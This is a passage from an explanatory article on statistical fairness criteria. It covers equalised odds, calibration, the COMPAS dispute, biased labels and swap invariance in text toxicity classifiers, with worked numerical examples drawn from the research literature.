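| Best score satisfying equalised odds | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% | 84% |

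An auditor with only these figures cannot tell whether the lender penalised applicants for their language or assessed their income. The correction also differs between the scenarios. In the shortcut scenario, the lender stops using language and relies on the financial record. In the income scenario, it has to start using group membership and demand a higher income from the richer group. It then approves people from the poorer group who have a 13% chance of repaying and rejects people from the richer group who have an 87% chance. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination", liken it to affirmative action, and defend it with their argument about lenders' incentives.

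Access to the features would not resolve this either. Numerically, income equals the financial record plus the group term, so a spreadsheet with unlabelled columns fits both scenarios. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the columns stand for or which of them causes repayment. Hardt and colleagues conclude that meeting or failing their criteria does not prove whether a model is fair, though a failure is a reason to investigate.

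The same limit applies to text. If a filter wrongly flags comments containing "gay" more often than other comments, its error rates do not show whether the cause is the word itself or something else common in those comments, such as quoted insults.

### The conflict with equal precision

In the lending example, a given value of the best score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups. The equalised odds score lacks this property, which is called calibration within groups. Except in a few special cases, calibration within groups conflicts with equal error rates whenever the groups' outcomes differ.

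The conflict is easiest to see with yes-or-no predictions. The matching property for these is equal precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are right. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. Among n people, a classifier finds TPR × p × n true positives, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every true positive it also makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p) × n people whose true outcome is negative gives the false positive rate:

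FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show that if two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both match. Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 0.7 in each group. The false positive rate is then 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. If each group has 1,000 people, the classifier wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who are actually negative in the first group and 90 of the 700 in the second.

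Under the equation, the rates can still match if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. They can also match if the classifier makes no false positives, even if it misses many actual positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score for people with a positive outcome in each group, and the same average score for people with a negative outcome in each group. All three are possible together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason is short. Let the two average scores be a for people with positive outcomes and b for people with negative outcomes. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

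p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, or b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a).

If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Relaxing calibration can remove its conflict with equalised odds. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion, "Spanning", which keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equalised odds even in non-trivial cases.

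### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It does not use race as an input. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, treating scores of 5 and above as high risk. The table shows ProPublica's error rates, as reported in *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), and the precision calculated from the same counts.

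| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a high-risk label (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Both were right about the numbers, but with base rates of 51% and 39%, no imperfect tool of this kind could have had both equal error rates and equally reliable labels.

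The theorem does not determine how large the gap has to be, or whether to give up equal precision or equal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that, to keep precision at 59% for both races and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision and use different cut-offs. She also found that criminal history did not explain the whole gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

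If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, the gap would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of two and a half months more than white defendants who would not reoffend, even if the scores were calibrated.

### One threshold can give different error rates

Suppose a judge knows each defendant's true risk and detains everyone above the same threshold. False positive rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. If many members of a group are just above the threshold, many of the people detained would have done no harm. Such mistakes will be rare in a group whose members are mostly at very low or very high risk.

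Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that this makes error rates a poor test of discrimination. The usual question in law and economics, they say, is whether the decision maker applies the same standard to borderline cases from each group. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the borderline. A higher false positive rate could mean that a group faces a stricter standard, or only that more of its members are at high risk.

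In the Broward County data used in the paper's example, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for a new violent offence. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the right threshold for everyone is a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is then to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper reverses these two figures, but its discussion only makes sense in this order.) Some white defendants would be detained at a risk level that society had judged acceptable. If most victims live in the offender's own community, Black communities would also suffer more violent crime.

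This is a strong argument against equalising false positive rates automatically, but it depends on the risk estimates being accurate and detention being equally harmful to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm could justify different thresholds. In a later version of the paper, also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that another available policy would serve all of the decision maker's aims better.

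Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the idea that equal error rates reward better data. In the Broward County data, the risk estimates were about as good for Black defendants as for white defendants. A randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. More information would not necessarily have closed the gap in false positive rates. The researchers closed it by blurring the scores of Black defendants until they were barely better than chance (57%). This counts against a rule that compares only false positive rates. A test for equalised odds would probably detect the blurring, because blurred scores also make the tool miss more of the Black defendants who reoffend.

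A false positive rate can fall when a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences, which brings 500 more such defendants before the court, and it releases them all. The false positive rate drops to 20% (300 of 1,500), although the court still detains the same 300 people and police have arrested 500 more.

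Calibration can also fail to reveal discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that tries to turn away Black applicants by judging everyone only by postcode and ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank would still reject creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas, which a comparison of true positive rates could reveal.

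### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that an algorithm can be fair without having equal error rates across groups. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores which room each person is in.

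Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If heads come up at the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. Yet the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people who get tails in room A and 40% in room B, and it misses 10% of the people who get heads in room A and 40% in room B. Precision also differs, at 75% in room A and 60% in room B. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. So if the algorithm is fair, none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

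One counterexample is logically enough, but this one is very unusual. Those 40 people can be divided into two rooms of 20 in about 138 billion ways, and only one gives exactly this arrangement. Large rooms filled at random would have nearly the same mix of coins, and so nearly the same error rates. When error rates differ between large groups of real people, chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the group is probably connected to the features or the outcome. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, affects people's lives and features, and that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

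*People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden, argues that there is a morally important difference between his coin example and most predictions about people. A coin's label describes that coin, while most predictions about people draw on data about other people who resemble them. A summary by the same authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute concludes that the criteria Hedden rejects "might even be necessary" for some widely used systems. Hedden partly answers this with a version of his example that uses ordinary predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan. If those people were then assigned to rooms at random, the error rates could differ between rooms without the algorithm being unfair to the people in either room. Because this answer relies on random groups, it does not show whether the same is true when the groups are races or sexes.

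Long gives the example of a teacher grading papers in two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs that the teacher gives are correct. However, the teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that unequal rates are not unfair to either group if they give nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

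Whether Filbert has a justified complaint depends on how the teacher graded the two sections. If the teacher applied one rubric to every paper, the A papers in section 2 must have looked more like B papers, and moving Filbert to section 1 would have changed nothing, as in the income scenario. But the teacher might have marked section 2 more harshly because most of its students deserve a B. Filbert's paper would then have had a better chance in section 1, and his complaint would be justified, as in the shortcut scenario. Long's argument works only if the procedure is the same for both groups, and error rates cannot establish that.

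Long's other main argument is about consequences. If COMPAS were used to decide who receives a cash grant meant for people at high risk of a new arrest, equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher cut-off for Black applicants, although they are the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity would similarly require the programme to give fewer grants to Black people or more to white people, because with ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS identifies 72% of the Black defendants who will have a new arrest and 52% of the white ones.

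Long would focus instead on where the threshold is set and why. If pretrial detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, that is a reason to set a higher threshold for detaining them, whatever the base rates. He also accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly, since needless detentions may do more harm per person when they are concentrated in one community.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) defends a version of ProPublica's comparison. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool's mistakes tend to count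 against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Hellman sees this difference as a sign that the data may be biased or that the tool may be adding to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself.

Hellman separates belief from action too sharply, because calibration affects how people are treated. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would hold Black defendants to a harsher standard. Hellman's ratio can also differ when nothing is wrong, as in Hedden's example, where it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. But Hellman, Hedden and Long all accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of a problem. The strength of that evidence is still disputed and will vary from case to case.

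Some critics think the debate relies too heavily on statistics. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) recommends moving from formal criteria to "substantive" fairness, which accounts for the social conditions around a decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that assessing harm requires studying the organisations that use the algorithms. For example, a judge may ignore a risk score or follow it only for some defendants. This limits what any statistical criterion, including calibration, can establish.

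### When the labels are wrong

Comparisons of error rates also rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but ProPublica could only count arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, comparisons of error rates can be badly misleading.

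Suppose 300 people out of 1,000 reoffend in each of two groups. Police arrest 240 of them in the first group and 150 in the second. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would have no recorded errors and would satisfy equalised odds, yet it would label 80% of the first group's reoffenders high risk and only 50% of the second's. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would appear to violate equalised odds, because every reoffender the police missed would count as a false positive. Its recorded false positive rate would be 8% in the first group (60 of 760) and 18% in the second (150 of 850).

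Toxicity labels have the same weakness. If raters mark harmless comments as toxic because they contain the word "gay", a filter that copies the raters will have error rates of zero when measured against their labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to biased labels in criminal justice, though they note that developers often predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor offences.

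The perfect predictor of reoffending does satisfy equal opportunity. Everyone the police caught really had reoffended, so its recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups. More generally, if the recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones, the true positive rate in the data will be about right. This is why an equal opportunity constraint can sometimes recover the best classifier from biased data, as the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved in 2019.

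Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In each group, 400 of the 500 people with strong applications became good workers, as did 100 of the 500 with weak applications. The best rule is to hire everyone with a strong application. But supervisors rated a random half of the good women as poor workers, so only 200 of the 500 women with strong applications are recorded as good workers.

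| Hiring rule | Mistakes according to the ratings | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Men with strong applications, no women | 450 | 700 |
| Everyone with a strong application | 550 | 400 |
| Nobody | 750 | 1,000 |

A model trained on the ratings to make as few mistakes as possible would hire no women. Equal opportunity forbids this, because the true positive rate would be 80% for men and zero for women. Of the rules that satisfy equal opportunity, hiring everyone with a strong application makes the fewest mistakes, even according to the biased ratings. Its recorded true positive rate is 80% for both sexes (400 of 500 men and 200 of 250 women). Equalised odds would reject this rule, because the good women with poor ratings raise the recorded false positive rate for women to 40%, against 20% for men.

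Whether the constraint recovers the best rule depends on how the supervisors misjudged women. In this example, it fails if they recognise a quarter of the good women or fewer, because hiring nobody then makes no more recorded mistakes than the best rule. It can also fail if they are especially likely to underrate women with strong applications, since the women they rated as good would no longer be a random sample of the good women. It also fails if the best rule has different true positive rates for men and women. The employer cannot check any of these conditions from the ratings alone.

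## Do equal error rates require the same answer when the group word changes?

Equal error rates do not require the same answer when the group word changes. A filter can have identical error rates for comments mentioning "gay" and "straight" and still change its answer whenever someone swaps the two words. It can also give the same answer after every swap and have very different error rates for the two sets of comments. Researchers have proved links between equal error rates and unchanged answers, but only under assumptions about how texts and labels are generated. The two requirements can conflict when the group word affects the correct label.

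### What the swap test measures

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave swap invariance its formal definition for text. They start from a list of group words. For a text x that contains one of these words, Φ(x) is the set of versions in which another word from the list takes its place. A model that gives each text a score f(x) satisfies "counterfactual token fairness", their name for swap invariance, if

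|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every swapped version x′ in Φ(x).

The tolerance ε is the largest difference in score that the developer will accept when the group word changes. One toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, a difference of 0.96, which exceeds any sensible tolerance.

Swap invariance compares a model's outputs on two versions of one text, so it doesn't require the true label Y. Equalised odds needs a correct label for every case because it compares error rates averaged over each group. Testing swap invariance does, however, require running the model on sentences that perhaps nobody has ever written. A filter that flags nothing passes both tests.

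The tolerance applies to scores, but users see only decisions. If the filter flags everything above 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions even though they are almost equal, while scores of 0.55 and 0.98 lead to the same decision. Many studies therefore also count flips, which are swaps that change the decision.

The idea comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which asks whether a decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. This comparison is much harder to define for a person than for a sentence. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of Bob, a Black defendant. It is unclear whether the right comparison is a Bob with white parents or a Bob whose parents also had white parents, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.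 A group swap avoids these questions because it changes only a word.

The definition can also be extended to chatbots, whose answers are prose. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask that two prompts that differ only in the group lead to roughly the same mix of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, though the wording may differ.

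### Why neither demand implies the other

Garg and colleagues argue that a model can satisfy either demand while completely failing the other. Their argument uses group words that occur in separate contexts. For example, suppose every toxic comment about gay people in a dataset contains one particular insult, every toxic comment about straight people contains a different one, and harmless comments contain neither.

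One filter flags the first insult only when it appears with "gay", and the second only when it appears with "straight". It makes no mistakes on this dataset, so it satisfies equalised odds. But if someone swaps the group word in any toxic comment, the filter no longer flags it. The error rates don't reflect this failure because the dataset contains none of the swapped comments.

Another filter flags only the first insult, whatever the group word, so it passes the swap test. But it catches every toxic comment about gay people and none about straight people, which is the largest possible gap in true positive rates.

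Trained models can behave like this second filter. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. To test swaps, they used an image editor to change the apparent sex of each face and kept the 230 edits that human annotators found convincing.

| Training method | Answers that change when sex changes | Equalised odds gap | Answers that change when hair length changes |
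|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Training for swap invariance | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Swap invariance plus imitation of the ordinary model | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

Training for swap invariance removed most of the flips, but the equalised odds gap grew slightly. Jung and colleagues attribute the increase to hair length, which correlates with sex in these photographs but is not caused by the facial features that the editor changes. A classifier that can no longer use sex as a shortcut may rely more on hair length. The swap-invariant classifier was the most sensitive to edits of hair length (last column), which supports this explanation.

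Their third method trains the classifier to match the ordinary model's average response to the two versions of each face. This reduced the classifier's reliance on hair length and cut the gap to 13.2 points, though accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. They also proved that a perfectly swap-invariant classifier's equalised odds gap cannot be larger than its greatest sensitivity to the correlated trait, so the gap is zero if the classifier also ignores that trait.

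The reverse happened in a second task, recognising smiles, where one method designed to equalise error rates cut the odds gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points but reduced the share of flips only from 18.1% to 16.1%.

These examples are faces, but text has close equivalents to hair length. Comments that mention "gay" may differ from comments that mention "straight" in their topics, dialect and typical insults. Swapping the group word changes none of these, so a model can pass the swap test and still use them.

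### When swap invariance does lead to equal rates

Whether swap invariance leads to equal error rates depends on what causes what. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) connects the swap test to the statistical criteria using causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect.

A text can be divided into the part that the group influences and the part that it does not. In a simple swap, the first part is the group word and the second is the rest of the text. A swap-invariant model, which gives the same answer when the group word changes, can use only the second part, so its error rates depend on what can be inferred about the group from that part.

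Causation between a text and its label can run in either direction. A film reviewer usually decides how good the film was and then writes a review to match, so the label (the star rating) causes the text. People vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes that label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) treats a film's genre as a cause of its plot description, and a news article's wording as a cause of its topic label.

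The group and the label can also be associated for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. A third factor may influence both (confounding), or both may affect whether an item gets into the dataset (selection). For example, suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre and rating would then be associated in the data even if they were unrelated among films in general.

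Veitch and colleagues proved three results:

| Causal structure | What swap invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Equalised odds |
| The text causes the label, and the group and label may be confounded but not selected | Demographic parity |
| The text causes the label, the group and label may be selected but not confounded, and their association is "purely spurious" | Equalised odds |

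The first result holds because, when the label causes the text, the rest of the text is connected to the group only through the label. Once the label is fixed, the rest of the text is independent of the group, and so is a prediction based only on it, which is the definition of equalised odds.

In the confounded case, the rest of the text is unrelated to the group, so the model flags both groups at the same rate. Equalised odds usually fails, because unrelated causes of an outcome become related among cases with the same outcome. Suppose book reviews get more helpful votes than equally well-written reviews of other products. Among reviews voted helpful, a badly written one is then more likely to be about a book. If book reviews also tend to be more positive, writing quality helps predict tone among the helpful reviews, even though the two are unrelated across all reviews.

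The two lenders from the previous section differ in the same way. A score that ignores the group satisfies equalised odds in the shortcut scenario, where repayment shapes the financial record, but not in the income scenario, where income causes repayment. Correcting the score in the income scenario to satisfy equalised odds makes it fail the swap test.

### Do toxic comments fit these graphs?

Toxicity labels usually come from raters who have read the comment, so the text causes the label. In this case, the theorem implies that a swap-invariant filter satisfies demographic parity, provided that the rest of the comment is unrelated to the group it mentions. Real comments often break this condition. Suppose comments about one group are more often toxic, but the toxicity always comes from words other than the group word. A perfect filter would be swap-invariant but fail demographic parity, for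 the reason given in the first section.

If we instead treat the author's hostility as the true label, the label causes the text, and the theorem guarantees equalised odds provided that hostile authors write the same way about both groups, apart from the group word. The example with two insults breaks this condition because the insult reveals the group even among toxic comments. Hair length breaks it in the same way for photographs.

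Veitch and colleagues name these restrictive graphs as the main limitation of their work. *Counterfactual Fairness* similarly states that, in decisions about people, demographic parity follows if a prediction uses only the part of a person's features that the group does not explain, and that part is independent of the group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) warns against dropping such conditions, stating that in general neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other, "not even approximately".

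### Equal rates do not guarantee equal answers

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that swap invariance implies equal error rates. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that the reverse inference can fail badly. Their example can be adapted to text as a filter whose developer tosses a coin for each comment. On heads, the filter flags the comment only if it says "gay", and on tails, only if it says "straight". The filter satisfies equalised odds because it flags half of the harmless comments and half of the toxic ones in each group, but for the same coin toss, swapping the group word always reverses its decision.

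Fawkes and Evans prove that no statistical condition of this kind limits how often swaps change a yes-or-no prediction. Equal error rates alone therefore set no limit, but low error rates can. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in each group, and the two sets of comments are alike apart from the group word. At most 10% of comments can be flagged only in their "gay" version and at most 10% only in their "straight" version, so swaps change the decision for at most 20%.

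Some methods of equalising error rates create swap failures. Suppose a developer equalises the rates by setting a removal threshold of 0.7 for comments that mention "gay" and 0.5 for those that mention "straight". A comment that scores 0.6 in both versions then stays online with "gay" but is removed with "straight".

Veitch and colleagues tested whether penalising unequal predictions makes a model more swap-invariant. The model's task was to predict the ratings of Amazon clothing reviews from their text. The researchers attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", and chose the reviews so that one ending appeared more often with high ratings and the other with low ratings. The model could therefore use the endings to help predict the rating.

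One penalty, like equalised odds, discouraged the model from treating the two endings differently among reviews with the same rating. This matches the causal structure, since the rating causes the review. The second penalty, like demographic parity, discouraged any overall difference between the endings. When the researchers switched the endings in the test reviews, the predicted label flipped in 1.4% of cases with the first penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the second. Making the second penalty strong enough to produce stable scores greatly reduced accuracy.

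They repeated the test with real words, swapping positive adjectives for negative ones. The model had to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", which does not depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. The product category influences the text, so equalised odds was again the matching penalty, and it made the model less sensitive to the swaps. The demographic parity penalty made the model more sensitive than no penalty did.

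These results suggest that equalising the right rates often brings a model closer to swap invariance, but doesn't guarantee it. A developer also has to know the causal structure to choose the penalty. The tests changed endings and adjectives that were irrelevant to the label by design, whereas group words may be relevant to it.

### Stable accuracy when the mix of groups changes

Where the label causes the input, equalised odds has a further benefit that does not depend on the swap test. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, prove that a model's average error then stays the same when the association between group and label changes. Their proof writes the average error as a weighted sum:

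average error = Σ P(Y = y) × [P(A = 0 | Y = y) × R₀ᵧ + P(A = 1 | Y = y) × R₁ᵧ].

Here R₀ᵧ and R₁ᵧ are the two groups' average errors among cases with true outcome y. If the model's scores satisfy equalised odds, R₀ᵧ equals R₁ᵧ, so changing their weights makes no difference.

The toxicity filter from the first section lacks this protection. If the share of harmless comments that mention "gay" rose from 46% to 90%, the filter's overall false positive rate would rise from 10.2% to 18.2%, even though the filter hadn't changed.

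Makar and D'Amour tested the idea on chest X-rays, where pneumonia and sex both affect the image. They selected the training data so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network learned to use sex as a shortcut. It performed best on new data with the same mix, but got worse quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. They trained another network on data reweighted to remove the association, with a penalty for representing the two sexes differently. It did worse than the ordinary network on the original mix, but better on the mixes that differed most from it. It also came closer to equalised odds than a network they had penalised directly for violating equalised odds.

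Grunenwald and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text with a different method, which favours cues that work equally well across several sets of training data. In nine tests, the method reduced accuracy on familiar data by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the misleading cue, the method was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate than ordinary training.

The guarantee covers only changes that leave the overall share of positive cases the same, along with the distribution of inputs for each combination of group and label. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups on patients from two US states, and by 12.86 points on patients from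 Colombia. The patients' ages, the frequency of the skin conditions and the photographs had all changed, so none of the requirements for preserving fairness were met.

### Three settings in which the criteria are equivalent

Anthis and Veitch describe three kinds of flawed data. In each, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies a particular statistical criterion.

- If the group affects how the label is recorded but not the true outcome, the matching criterion is demographic parity. For example, police may be more likely to record crimes by one race although both races commit them equally often.
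- If the group and the label both affect who gets into the dataset, it is equalised odds. A hospital's laboratory data might include mostly people who are ill or well off.
- If the group and the features both affect who gets into the dataset, it is calibration within groups. A bank's records might cover only people whose finances and background led them to choose that bank.

They checked this by adding an invented protected attribute and each of the three flaws to census data on income. The table shows how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from meeting each criterion.

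| Flaw in the data | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label recorded differently by group | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection by group and label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by group and features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the criterion identified by the theory is close to zero. Counterfactual fairness can therefore require either equalised odds or one of the criteria that conflict with it.

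The experiment also shows that biased data can make a fair predictor look worse than it is. When selection depended on group and label, the fair predictor was less accurate than an unconstrained model on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the original data without the bias (86.6% against 85.7%).

Anthis and Veitch can claim an equivalence, which Fawkes and Evans's result seems to rule out, because they assume "faithfulness", meaning that no two causal effects cancel out exactly. The coin-tossing filter violates this assumption because its bias against "gay" in half of the comments exactly offsets its bias against "straight" in the other half. Exact cancellation may be rare in nature, but a developer who adjusts a model until its error rates match creates it on purpose. Equal error rates are therefore weakest as evidence of swap invariance when someone has tuned the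 model to achieve them.

### What changes when the group word carries meaning

The equivalences also assume that the association between group and label is purely spurious. Anthis and Veitch explain this as meaning that changing the group would not change the label, and changing the label would not change the group. Veitch and colleagues express it as a formula:

Y is independent of X, given the group and the part of X that the group does not influence.

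For a plain group word, the formula does not rule out the difficult cases. The group word and the rest of the text together make up the whole comment, so the condition holds automatically. The swap test depends instead on the verbal explanation, which requires that replacing the group word leave the correct label unchanged.

Equal error rates do not require the same answer when the group word changes. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight" because people use "gay" as an insult. If the first is correctly labelled toxic and the second non-toxic, a perfect classifier gives them different answers and fails the swap test. It still satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no errors for any group. A perfect classifier passes the swap test only if no swap changes the correct label.

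When swapping the group word changes whether a sentence is toxic, a swap-invariant filter must be wrong about one of the two versions. Suppose a dataset contains 100 toxic comments about group G and 100 about group H. Forty of the comments about G and five of those about H are toxic only because of the group word, and would be harmless if they named the other group. A swap-invariant filter that misses these 45 comments but catches all the other toxic ones has a true positive rate of 0.60 for G and 0.95 for H.

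The gap of 0.35 is the difference between the two shares, 40% and 5%. If both shares were 40%, the filter would satisfy equal opportunity with a true positive rate of 0.60 for each group, although it would miss 80 toxic comments.

The filter could instead flag both versions of each doubtful sentence. It would then catch all 200 toxic comments, but it would also flag harmless comments with the same wording about the other group. Suppose there are 900 harmless comments about each group, and that 90 of those about H have wording that would be toxic about G, while 9 of those about G have wording that would be toxic about H.

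| Filter | Group G: true positive rate, false positive rate | Group H: true positive rate, false positive rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags neither version | 0.60, 0 | 0.95, 0 | 45 |
| Flags both versions | 1.00, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.10 | 99 |
| Uses the group word correctly | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0 |

A filter that flags both versions wrongly removes comments about H instead of missing abuse of G. The filter that uses the group word is the only one that satisfies equalised odds here, and the only one that fails the swap test.

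The harm from flagging the harmless versions too depends on how often people write them. If nobody wrote them, flagging them would do no harm, and the filter would be swap-invariant and make no errors on the data. People may almost never write "That's so straight", for example. Other harmless versions could be common, and a filter that flagged them would remove ordinary conversation.

The developer cannot close the 0.35 gap by setting a separate threshold for each group, because that would break swap invariance. Lowering one threshold for everyone might catch more of the 40 comments about G, but it would also flag their harmless counterparts about H. Garg and colleagues warn that demanding equal predictions in such cases can harm the more vulnerable group, and a filter that misses 40% of the abuse aimed at G would harm that group.

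Swap invariance can discard useful information even when the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues consider a signal that appears only when a certain label and a certain group occur together, such as a phrase that only hostile writers use and that they use about only one group. A swap-invariant model cannot use the phrase, although it would help predict the label reliably on every website. Grunenwald and colleagues found a related trade-off in their experiments. Actors' names carry meaning of their own, and pushing a model too strongly to ignore them reduced its accuracy.

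The obvious remedy is to apply the swap test only where the correct answer stays the same. Garg and colleagues allow for this by removing the other swaps from Φ(x). *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a formal version for decisions about people, "individual equalized counterfactual odds", which compares the predictions for a person and their counterfactual only when both have the same true outcome. For chatbots, Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the person's race or gender matters to a good answer, and trained for consistency only on the pairs where it doesn't.

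With this restriction, a perfect classifier passes both tests. Imperfect classifiers can still pass either test and fail the other. The example with two insults still applies, because none of its swaps changed the correct label. The restricted test also loses one of the original's main attractions, that it needed no labels. Someone has to decide the correct answer for sentences that may never have appeared in any dataset, and Garg and colleagues note that this decision depends on the task and the cultural sensitivities of the people it serves.

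## Does training a model to ignore group words equalise its error rates?

Training a model to ignore group words usually makes its answers more stable when someone swaps the words, but it doesn't reliably equalise error rates. In toxicity detection, it has tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates and has sometimes widened the gap in true positive rates. In occupation classification, it has left most of the gap in error rates. Researchers ran the original experiments between 2018 and 2022, on models far smaller than today's.

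### How group words became a sign of toxicity

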